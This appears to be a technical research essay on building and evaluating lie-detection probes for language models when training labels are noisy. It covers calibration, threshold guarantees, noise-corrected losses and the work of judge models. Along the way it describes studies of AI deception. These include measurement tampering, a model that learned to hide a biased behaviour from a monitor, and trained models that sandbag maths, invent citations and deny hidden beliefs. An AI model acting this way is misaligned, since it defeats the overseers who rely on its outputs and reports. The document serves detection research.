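The most reliable remedy is to review some transcripts from the new data. For each new setting, Landesberg and Narayan routinely collect a few trusted labels and test whether the calibrated estimates are right on average. Four of their five configurations passed or served as the baseline. The fifth, which had instructions to be unhelpful, failed because the calibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31. When a setting fails this test, they recommend either refitting the curve or making no claim about the absolute level.

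In the example above, the calibration predicts 11.8% deception, or about 12 lies in 100 deployed transcripts, but reviewers would expect to find only about one. Checking 100 transcripts can't measure a 1% rate with any precision, but it is enough to reject an estimate twelve times too high.

### A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate

A developer who deploys a probe may care less about an unbiased estimate than about guaranteeing that the probe flags no more than, say, 1% of honest conversations. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a limit on one kind of error and minimises the other within that limit.

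With correct labels, a simple method provides the promise. The developer sets aside n honest transcripts that the probe hasn't trained on, sorts their scores and uses one of the scores as the threshold. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the true false-positive rate at the k-th lowest score exceeds the limit α:

P(true rate > α) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j transcripts out of n. The developer takes the lowest score for which this chance is below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs enough transcripts. For a limit of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, the minimum is 299, and with exactly that many the threshold is the highest score of all.

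*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee on the false-positive rate still holds when labels are wrong at random. The transcripts labelled honest include some lies, whose high scores push the threshold up, so the true false-positive rate is lower than the measured one. The higher threshold also causes the loss of recall described above. In the paper's example, 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the classes are two standard deviations apart and the false-positive limit is 5%. The threshold ends up at a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and the classifier catches 30% of positives instead of 64%.

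Their correction rests on the difference between the measured and the true rate at any threshold:

measured − true false-positive rate = (1 − NPV) / (PPV + NPV − 1) × (measured recall − measured false-positive rate)

Apart from PPV and NPV, everything on the right comes from the faulty labels. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the transcripts labelled honest into three parts and those labelled deceptive into two, and train the probe on one part of each.
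2. Score the second honest part and sort the scores, which become the candidate thresholds. For each one, compute an upper limit on the measured false-positive rate that holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. Use the remaining two parts to estimate the difference in the formula at each candidate threshold, and subtract it from the upper limit. If the estimate is negative, subtract nothing.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than α.

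In the running example, the fraction in the formula is 0.053/0.614 = 0.086. For the probe with a true AUROC of 0.95, a true false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a measured rate of 3.6%. With exact values for PPV and NPV and plenty of data, the algorithm would find the threshold that gives these rates and raise recall from 18% back to almost 50%.

Exact values are rarely available, and unbiased estimates aren't good enough. If the developer overestimates the number of hidden lies among the transcripts labelled honest, the correction is too large and the threshold too low. If NPV were estimated at 0.93 instead of 0.947, an error well within the margin of a 200-transcript check, the probe's true false-positive rate would be 2.2%, more than double the promised limit. Yao and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that estimates centred on the true values break the guarantee. Their algorithm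 needs values that don't understate the labels' accuracy, and they expect experts in the field to supply them.

The upper ends of the intervals from a validation substudy could serve this purpose. For the running example, they are about 0.98 for NPV and 0.73 for PPV. With those values the guarantee holds, but recall rises only from 18% to about 25%. The guarantee also assumes that transcripts are independent, that the probe's scores tend to be higher for transcripts labelled deceptive, and that labelling errors are unrelated to the scores. The last assumption matters most because a probe that has learned the labeller's mistakes gives high scores to the honest transcripts that the labeller wrongly flags. Those transcripts are missing from the group labelled honest, so the measured false-positive rate is too low and the guarantee can fail even without any correction.

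If reviewers have already checked 400 random transcripts, a simpler option is to set the threshold at the highest score among the honest ones. About 320 will be honest, more than the 299 the original method needs. This threshold would typically catch about 30% of lies, slightly more than the cautious correction does, and the guarantee would hold whether or not the probe shares the labeller's mistakes.

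## Training a probe that allows for label errors

A developer who knows a labeller's error rates can build them into training instead of only correcting the test score. For a difference of means, this takes two lines of algebra. The average of each labelled group is a known mixture of the two true averages, and solving for those in the running example gives

μ₁ = 1.543 μ₊ − 0.543 μ₋

μ₀ = 1.086 μ₋ − 0.086 μ₊

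Nouri and colleagues correct counts of exposed patients in much the same way, using what epidemiologists call the matrix method. The method fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because both labelled groups then contain the same mixture of the two true classes. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, the corrected probe points in the same direction as the uncorrected one, but its threshold improves, moving from 50% to 73% of the way from μ₋ to μ₊.

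Logistic regression needs a more elaborate correction, and so does any probe whose label errors depend on style. Searches for experiments from 2025 and 2026 that applied such corrections to probes on language-model activations found only ones that filtered out suspect examples. None tested likelihood corrections, noise-corrected losses, imputation or simulation-extrapolation, so the effect of these methods on a probe has to be worked out from examples like the running one.

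### Error rates in the likelihood

Ordinary logistic regression treats s(w · x + b), where s is the logistic function, as the probability of a positive label. The corrected version treats it as the probability of deception and adds the labeller's mistakes:

P(label = 1 | x) = 0.10 + 0.70 s(w · x + b)

Training searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable under this formula. When using the probe, the developer drops the 0.10 and the 0.70 and reads s(w · x + b) as the chance that a transcript is deceptive.

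The correction mostly affects labels that strongly disagree with the probe's prediction. Suppose the probe gives a transcript a 1% chance of being deceptive, but the transcript is labelled deceptive. In ordinary logistic regression, the label pushes the probe's score up with a gradient of size 0.99. With the correction, the gradient's size is only 0.065, because the label is probably a false positive.

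This correction removes the bias but can't restore the information lost to label errors. A label from this labeller provides 0.49 times as much information about w as a correct label if the transcript has a 50% chance of being deceptive, and only 0.05 times as much if the chance is 1%. The corrected loss can also have several local minima, so it is sensible to start the search from an ordinary probe.

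Epidemiologists call this a model for a misclassified outcome. Machine learning researchers call it forward correction, and they put the error rates into a transition matrix that converts the predicted chances of each true status into chances of each label. Researchers in both fields have made the same refinements. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) assumes that honest companies never carry a fraud label but that some frauds go unnoticed, at a rate it estimates separately for each company. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, predict diabetes from survey data on diagnoses. They also assume no false positives, and they assume that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them.

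A developer could treat the theatrical labeller in the same way, using 0.18 + 0.62 s(w · x + b) for theatrical transcripts and 0.02 + 0.78 s(w · x + b) for plain ones. The label errors would then no longer tilt the probe towards style. If the developer used the average error rates for both styles, most of the tilt would remain.

Label error rates can't be estimated from faulty labels alone without restrictive assumptions, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*. Mikhaeil and colleagues face the same problem and solve it with outside knowledge. In their simulation of crime and arrests, the corrected model predicted about as well as one trained on the true outcomes, but they had centred their assumptions about the unidentifiable quantities on the true values. A developer would need a validation substudy to centre those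 assumptions anywhere near the true values.

The probe's direction, at least, doesn't always depend on the error rates. With random errors, the chance of a positive label still rises with w · x, even if the curve is no longer logistic. Menon and colleagues prove that the Isotron algorithm, which learns the curve and w together, works on such labels. Under some conditions, their proof also covers errors that are more common in borderline cases, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on an example's style.

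### A corrected loss for each label

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published a different correction in 2013. It leaves the probe's formula alone and changes what each label contributes to the loss. If ℓ₊ is the loss a transcript would incur with a positive label and ℓ₋ the loss with a negative one, the contributions are

positive label: [specificity × ℓ₊ − (1 − sensitivity) × ℓ₋] / J = 1.286 ℓ₊ − 0.286 ℓ₋

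negative label: [sensitivity × ℓ₋ − (1 − specificity) × ℓ₊] / J = 1.143 ℓ₋ − 0.143 ℓ₊

These weights make the average come out right. A deceptive transcript has a positive label 80% of the time and a negative one 20% of the time, so its expected contribution is

0.8 × (1.286 ℓ₊ − 0.286 ℓ₋) + 0.2 × (1.143 ℓ₋ − 0.143 ℓ₊) = ℓ₊

For an honest transcript, the same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives ℓ₋. So over many transcripts, the corrected loss matches the loss on perfect labels for every w.

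For logistic regression, the correction amounts to replacing the usual targets of 1 and 0 with 1.286 and −0.143, which are (1 − 0.10)/0.70 and (0 − 0.10)/0.70. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to individual labels. In the running example, the new targets average 0.20, the true share of lies.

No probability can reach 1.286, however, so a positive label always pushes the score higher. If there are fewer transcripts than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit every label, and training will then increase the weights without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this, but the researcher has to choose its size. Kantamneni and colleagues normally chose between probing methods by validation AUROC, but not in their label-noise experiments, because the validation labels were also corrupted. A few hundred transcripts with checked labels could serve as the validation set instead.

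The corrected loss's other weakness is that it divides by J. For Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's answers in Fiedler's experiment, J was 0.09, and a negative label would contribute about 8.3 ℓ₋ − 7.3 ℓ₊ to the loss. Nearly all of this cancels on average, but the variance it adds doesn't, and that variance grows as 1/J². Even at a J of 0.70, the label of a transcript with a 1% chance of being deceptive adds about 20 times as much variance as a correct label would. The likelihood method gives such labels little influence, so it usually needs less data. But the corrected loss leads to the same probe as perfect labels would even when the true relationship isn't logistic, which the likelihood method can't guarantee.

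Symmetric losses, for which ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ add up to a constant, can be used without knowing the error rates. The simplest is the unhinged loss, which is 1 minus the score for a positive label and 1 plus the score for a negative one. If both labelled groups have equal total weight and the length of w is fixed, the best w is parallel to μ₊ − μ₋. A difference of means may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants a good ranking under random errors.

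All of these methods work less well on realistic errors. Chew and colleagues observe that corrections often assume random or class-dependent label flips because little is known about how annotation errors arise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier research in which the language model BERT was robust to synthetic label noise but did much worse when the noise depended on the text.

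### Imputing the true status

Multiple imputation treats the true status as missing data, known only for the transcripts in the validation substudy:

1. On the checked transcripts, fit a model that predicts true status from the label and anything else that might matter, such as style.
2. Draw one plausible version of that model, to reflect how uncertain it is after a few hundred checks.
3. Use it to draw a true status at random for every unchecked transcript, and train a probe on the completed dataset.
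4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 20 times and average the probes. The variance of the result is the average variance within the completed datasets plus (1 + 1/20) times the variance between them.

The model in the first step has to use the activations as well as the label. If it uses only the label, it marks a random two-thirds of the positively labelled transcripts as deceptive, including many honest ones, and the difference of means shrinks from 0.614 of its true length to 0.43. Because 400 checks with about 80 lies are too few to fit a model with thousands of predictors, a developer would have to summarise the activations, for instance with the score of a preliminary probe trained on different transcripts.

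Imputation is more promising for errors that follow style. With the theatrical labeller, 53% of the theatrical transcripts labelled deceptive are deceptive, compared with 91% of the plain ones. Among transcripts labelled honest, 6% of the theatrical ones and 5% of the plain ones are deceptive. Imputing from label and style at these rates makes half of the imputed lies theatrical, which is the correct share, and removes the 16° tilt. If the rates were estimated from 400 random checks, the tilt would be zero on average but could be around 10° in either direction. The tilt also remains if nobody thinks to include style in the imputation model.

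### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, adds errors to the labels to measure how they change the result. The original labels already contain one round of the labeller's errors. The developer applies the same error rates again, flipping 20% of the positive labels to negative and 10% of the negative labels to positive, then trains a new probe and averages the result over many repetitions. The developer does the same with two extra rounds of flips, fits a curve to the results at zero, one and two extra rounds, and extends it to minus one, where the labels would contain no errors.

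In the running example, the length of the difference of means is 0.614 of its true value with the original labels, 0.400 after one extra round and 0.268 after two. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.91 at minus one extra rounds. This is much closer to the true value of 1 than 0.614 is, but it still falls short because the true curve isn't quadratic.

For the theatrical labeller, flipping labels at the average rates shrinks the style component and the deception component equally. The tilt is 16° in every round, and so is the extrapolated tilt. The extra noise has to follow style as the labeller's own errors do, with 18% false positives for theatrical transcripts and 2% for plain ones:

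| Extra rounds of noise | Deception component | Style component | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 49° |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.272 | 34° |
| 0 (original labels) | 0.614 | 0.175 | 16° |
| −1 (extrapolated) | 0.898 | 0.042 | 3° |

SIMEX works with any kind of probe because it only changes the labels. But it requires the same error rates as the other methods, and extrapolation magnifies chance variation, which is a serious problem for a vector with thousands of weights. SIMEX is better suited to estimating a single number, such as a tilt. It may work badly for AUROC, though, because a curve fitted to one side of the sharp drop in Subhash and Josh's experiments would give little information about the other side.

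### Deleting and relabelling suspect examples

Developers more often try to find and remove the wrong labels. Confident learning, one of the methods tested in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (2026), uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how many examples of each class are mislabelled as the other. The developer deletes that many suspect examples and retrains on the rest.

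Hard examples look much like mislabelled ones. Suppose a probe separates lies from honest answers by two standard deviations, and the developer deletes every transcript in the running example whose label contradicts the probe. The share of wrong labels falls from 12% to 2.5%. But about 317 of the 2,000 lies are subtle enough that the probe classifies them as honest. The developer deletes the 254 of these with correct labels and keeps the 63 with wrong ones, so every subtle lie left in the training set is labelled "honest".

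*AutoRefine* (2026), which calibrates models that judge code changes, flipped a quarter of the labels at random and had Claude Opus 4.8 set aside those it doubted. Among 127 tasks where failures weren't visible in the code, the share of wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%. But of the examples labelled as failures, Claude set aside 20 of the 27 genuine failures as well as 19 of the 21 successes. Deleting everything labelled a failure would have lowered the share of wrong labels just as much. In a second test, where defects were often visible, Claude told the two apart better, setting aside 16 of 73 genuine failures and 13 of 24 successes mislabelled as failures. In both tests it kept most of the failures labelled as successes, which the researchers attribute to a prompt that favoured keeping good changes.

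Errors that follow style are even harder to filter out, because the probe has learned them. If a developer cleans the theatrical labeller's data with the probe that tilts 16°, the share of wrong labels falls from 12% to 3.4%, but the retrained probe still tilts 13°. Replacing the disputed labels with the probe's own predictions, instead of deleting them, increases the tilt slightly, to 17°. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) argues more generally that having good reason to reject a label doesn't justify trusting a replacement from a model trained on the same noisy data. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that suspect labels are eventually corrected, but acknowledges that real relabelling can miss errors or add new ones.

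*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a way to estimate separate error rates for each input. The method divides the data into clean and suspicious examples, trains one network to imitate the errors in the suspicious ones, and uses those imitated errors to train a second network to estimate the rates. But if the initial division groups hard, correctly labelled examples with mislabelled ones, the mistake carries over to the estimated rates.

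Probe developers also filter with judge models, which don't depend on the probe. In the largest case, Hollinsworth and colleagues generated 455,899 transcripts and kept a transcript only if four inexpensive judges all agreed with its label. They also left out some transcripts from large categories without having them judged, and ended up with 208,145. They informally estimate that the filtering cut the error rate from around 6% to less than 2%.

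The team doesn't report a probe trained on unfiltered data, so the filter's benefit to the probe is unknown. The filter also changed the mix of training examples, because judges could answer "ambiguous" or "unverifiable" and either answer removed the transcript. At an earlier stage, judges rejected many deceptive answers written by models but accepted all the ones copied from templates, so the team limited short templates to 30% of the deceptive examples. The four judges used the same rubric as Claude Fable 5, the reference standard for the final error rate, so neither the filter nor the final check would catch label errors caused by a mistake in the rubric.

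Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they share a bias. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reversed up to 20% of the reference labels for 2,000 pairs of chatbot answers. It chose pairs where judges prone to favouring an answer for its position had already backed the answer that the original label rejected. With 20% of the labels reversed, the majority verdict was right for only 79.1% of the pairs on which at least three-quarters of the judges agreed. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second pass labels each example without seeing the intended answer, and the example is kept only if the new label matches that answer. The second pass can still make the same mistake as the first, even though it cannot copy it.

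How well judges find wrong labels also depends on the data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared two judges' joint verdicts with one annotator's blind labels on a collection of difficult images. The judges had found about two-thirds of the wrong labels in most parts of the collection, but almost none in the part taken from a dataset called ImageNet-A. Filters can also delete valid examples. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) warns that filtering on its own measure of noise could do this to underrepresented groups. For a deception probe, such a group might be a rare kind of lie.

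Filtering may achieve little even when it does no harm. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used several methods to find and delete apps that might be mislabeled, and none raised AUROC above the baseline. The 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged made up less than 1% of the data, too few to matter. One detector flagged about a third of the apps, and deleting those removed more useful information than noise. The closest test on language-model probes filtered the evaluation data and didn't retrain the probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes differed by 0.095 in AUROC between registers of medical text. Dropping the rewritten answers that judge models marked as unfaithful changed this gap by at most 0.0023, so bad rewrites are unlikely to explain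 it.

### More labels or better ones

With random errors, the 10,000 labels in the running example are worth about 4,300 correct ones, or 0.43 each. Checking a randomly chosen label raises its value to 1, a gain of 0.57, so a random check is worth only about 1.3 new labels. A person may take minutes to check a transcript that a judge model can label for a fraction of a cent, so it is usually better to spend money on more labels than on random checks.

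Checking only the positive labels adds much more information per check, because false positives cause most of the information loss. If reviewers check all 2,400 positive labels and correct the errors, the dataset becomes as informative as about 7,600 correct labels. Each check then adds the equivalent of 1.4 correct labels, as much as three new unchecked labels. When only 1% of transcripts are deceptive, there are 1,070 positive labels, and correcting the errors among them raises the dataset's equivalent size from about 510 correct labels to 8,000. Each of those checks adds as much information as nearly 140 new unchecked labels.

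When label errors follow style, extra labels don't reduce the tilt at all. How much this matters depends on the size of the dataset. The next table extends the earlier simplified model of a difference-of-means probe in 4,096 dimensions to other dataset sizes and to the theatrical labeller. It shows the probe's AUROC against the true status.

| Training transcripts | Correct labels | Random errors | Theatrical labeller |
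|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.634 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 10,000 | 0.865 | 0.815 | 0.807 |
| 100,000 | 0.915 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

Random variation worsens the probe's results far more than the tilt does at 10,000 transcripts, but at a million, the tilt accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first and last columns.

The first row shows why 400 checked transcripts make a poor training set on their own. They are more useful for estimating a few numbers, such as a threshold or the error rates for each style, while the large set is used to fit the thousands of weights. In the theatrical example, a developer who can check 2,400 transcripts would do better to correct every positive label, which also removes the tilt because all the errors that depend on style are false positives.

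### A small trusted set and a large unreliable one

These methods all need checks on the kind of transcript that causes the errors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where such checks are impossible. Measurement tampering means that an AI system manipulates the measurements of its success instead of succeeding, for example by forcing software tests to pass. Humans may understand simple behaviour well enough to rule out tampering, but not the more complicated behaviour that a system learns later.

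Each of their four datasets therefore has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. In one dataset, short programs try to protect a diamond in a vault or steal it. Three measurements record the greatest shine and hardness found in the vault and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. A program can tamper with them by leaving a hard rock in the vault and overwriting the code that prints the description.

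The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the diamond is safe and all three measurements are positive. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone. If we label the diamond safe whenever all three measurements are positive, PPV is 0.80, specificity is about 0.83 and sensitivity is close to 1. By these figures, the measurements give better labels than the labeller in the running example.

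Yet the corrections for random errors would be useless here, because every false positive is a case of tampering, which makes the errors extremely differential. The trusted part can't serve as a validation substudy because it contains no tampering by design. A developer who measured error rates there would find no errors, so the corrected likelihood would be the same as the ordinary one. Roger and colleagues therefore scored detectors only on how well they told real successes from fake ones. A classifier that perfectly predicted the measurements would do no better than chance on that task. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

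The larger probe studies since then have mostly used data whose labels can be checked. A judge can check the contradictions in Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, for example. Tyagi and Heimersheim still divide their data into a scarce part and a plentiful part, but the scarce part is verified misbehaviour and the plentiful part is ordinary examples. In real use, some of the ordinary transcripts would contain misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. A few such cases would barely change the average of the negative examples. The greater risk is that the unnoticed misbehaviour differs in kind from the verified misbehaviour, because the probe would then have no positive examples of it.

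## When nobody can establish the true label

All the corrections so far compare labels with a reference standard that is right or nearly right. A careful reviewer can supply one for spam or for a wrong answer to a factual question. To label deception, the reviewer also has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the transcript may not show either. For this reason, *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, calls strategic deception fundamentally harder to measure than false output. The same difficulty led Smith and colleagues to argue that the field lacks reliably labelled examples.

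### The argument against existing deception labels

Developers want a detector to catch a capable model that deliberately misleads them, so the test examples have to show deliberate deception, Smith and colleagues argue. They call this strategic deception and define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript strategically deceptive is therefore a claim about beliefs and aims. The text can't support that claim if something else could have produced the same words, and Smith and colleagues describe three things that could.

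Behaviour that misleads someone may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Habit is the likelier explanation if it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it. Similarly, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor failed to detect. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some groups. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle it.

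Role-play can also make the true label hard to establish. In one MASK example, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's rule labels the answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since an actor who speaks a false line doesn't deceive the audience.

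Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When asked who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. This is weak evidence about role-play. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may raise a doubt the model didn't have while it was answering the president. A model could also suspect a test and still try to deceive whoever is running it.

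The third possibility is that the prompt changes the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A labeller that compares answers across contexts would call Gemini's later claim to be Qwen a lie. But it was much harder to get Gemini to drop this claim than to drop a MASK role. After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself almost always restored its usual identity. Restoring it after the Qwen prompt took either long questioning with convincing evidence or prompts that resembled a jailbreak.

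Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt, because it readily dropped the role when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". This evidence isn't decisive, because the word "pretend" marks the role as temporary and an obedient model would therefore also give it up sooner.

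More careful observation may not settle such cases. Biologists can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the aims are uncertain, and the beliefs can change with the context. A conversation also provides no actions to compare with the model's words, and a model keeping up a lie will answer further questions falsely. Smith and colleagues don't rule out identifying deception, and they expect better evidence from software agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

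### Other sources of labels

One alternative is to ignore intent and label only known falsehoods, where a model states something it believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them could still expose a scheming model if someone asked the model directly about its plans. Smith and colleagues find this approach promising but think most of the difficulties remain. A model may produce a false sentence by reflex, it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. The approach also misses deception that uses only true statements.

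Researchers can also label examples using the model's written reasoning, where a stated plan to mislead is usually unambiguous. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, because complicated deception still seems to require written reasoning. But this method labels any deception missing from the written reasoning as honest, so it can't show whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

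In the running example, suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 deceptive transcripts contain a stated plan, and that only those 1,500 are labelled deceptive. A probe that detects only stated plans gets an AUROC of 1 against these labels, although its true AUROC is 0.875. A perfect deception probe gets only 0.97, because it also flags the other 500 deceptive transcripts, which are labelled honest. A developer who picked the probe with the higher score would choose one that misses a quarter of the deceptive transcripts.

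Smith and colleagues also suggest studying misbehaviour that arises without prompting, for instance when an agent cheats on a programming task. Researchers can then compare what the agent does with what it says, but its behaviour has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but point out that nobody could demonstrate this without examples of strategic deception.

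One proposed test needs no label for any individual statement. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one gets the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. The players' roles must be chosen carefully, because in a game like Werewolf a detector could succeed by recognising who is the werewolf instead of who is lying.

### Models with verified beliefs

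Another approach is to build models whose beliefs are known. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Together they cover seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations on AI safety, doing badly on mathematics questions in English, or assuming that the user is a woman. Each model acts on its hidden belief and denies it when asked.

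To make these models, the team wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the original model's responses under that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits to them. They then trained the model on the edited responses without the prompt. Training on reasoning that states the belief might only teach a model to recite it, so they also tested some models on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" depends on the speaker's gender. The older Qwen models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases, and the newer ones did so in 78%. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

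The team tested four lie detectors:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript, including the reasoning.
- The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, learned from the activations of a model that had been told to be honest or deceptive about simple facts.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read the activations at the point where the model answered "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it had just lied.
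- The Unrelated Questions classifier used logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. It compared those for "yes" and "no" after 50 questions that had nothing to do with the lie.

For comparison, the team used ordinary trivia questions with prompts that told or encouraged the model to lie. The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

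| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Part of the Apollo probe's fall comes from its threshold, which the team set on ordinary conversations. If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The probe's scores therefore still carried some information about which answers were lies.

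A further test helps explain the drop. The team gave an untrained Qwen the original system prompt about the user's gender, which made it hide the same belief. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier again did no better than chance, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training the model probably caused that probe's drop.

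Cooney and colleagues admit that their approach is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie, so their test can contain only lies that some method can detect. The judge's lead depends heavily on readable reasoning. On the prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which reasons at length before answering. The team also warns that some of its labels may be wrong.

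Researchers also cannot rely on a model's own account of itself. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it had never been trained to show. For each behaviour, 17.5% to 20% of the questions produced a false confession, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Llama's high rate matters because Llama 3.3 70B is the most common starting point for model organisms.

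### Hidden facts and unclear categories

Two problems can leave a reviewer unable to label a transcript. In the first, a true label exists but is hard to observe. For example, in one MASK conversation, a visitor asks a church assistant, played by the model, about rodents. The model admitted that staff knew of them, but invented the detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks only whether the staff knew. The label is wrong by any ordinary definition of a lie, and someone who reads the whole conversation can see that. This is measurement error, and a validation substudy could estimate the labelling's sensitivity.

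Sometimes the category itself is unclear. When a model plays a secret service agent, a reviewer could know everything about its computations and still not know whether deception in a role should count. Nobody can calculate a probe's sensitivity until someone decides which transcripts count as deceptive. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. On that view, two different beliefs may sometimes predict a model's behaviour equally well, and no further fact would decide between them.

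In the running example, suppose that 600 of the 2,000 deceptive transcripts are role-play and that the labeller flags 480 of these. If role-play counts as deception, PPV is 0.67. If it doesn't, the same labels have a PPV of 0.47, because only 1,120 of the 2,400 positive labels are right. Each figure is correct under its own definition. The second definition also makes the errors differential, because the wrongly flagged transcripts include a large group with a common style that activations surely encode.

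A clearer definition can fix this problem, though better measurement can't. A developer can state which cases count as misbehaviour, report results with and without the disputed ones, and let reviewers mark a transcript as unclear. Many labelling procedures hide the problem instead. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has to answer "none" when the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation, so every unclear case becomes an example of honesty.

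### Error rates from two imperfect labellers

When a fact exists but nobody can observe it directly, epidemiologists can sometimes estimate the error rates of imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement between them. The method is called latent class analysis because each case's true class is latent, or hidden. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how it works with two tests and two populations.

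Applied to transcripts, there are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each labeller, and the share of deceptive transcripts in each population. Each population sorts transcripts into four groups, which both labellers, only the first, only the second or neither calls deceptive. The four proportions add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth, and two populations supply six. For instance, the share that both labellers call deceptive is

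sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × π + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − π)

Six equations of this kind are enough to find six unknowns under three assumptions that *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists. The two populations must have different rates of the condition, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must err independently among cases with the same true status. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which both labellers do worse than guessing, so the researcher has to assume that J is positive.

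Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that one test missed 3.4% of infections and the other 3.1%. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. But this check included only sick patients, so it couldn't reveal false positives that the two tests shared. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests work in similar ways.

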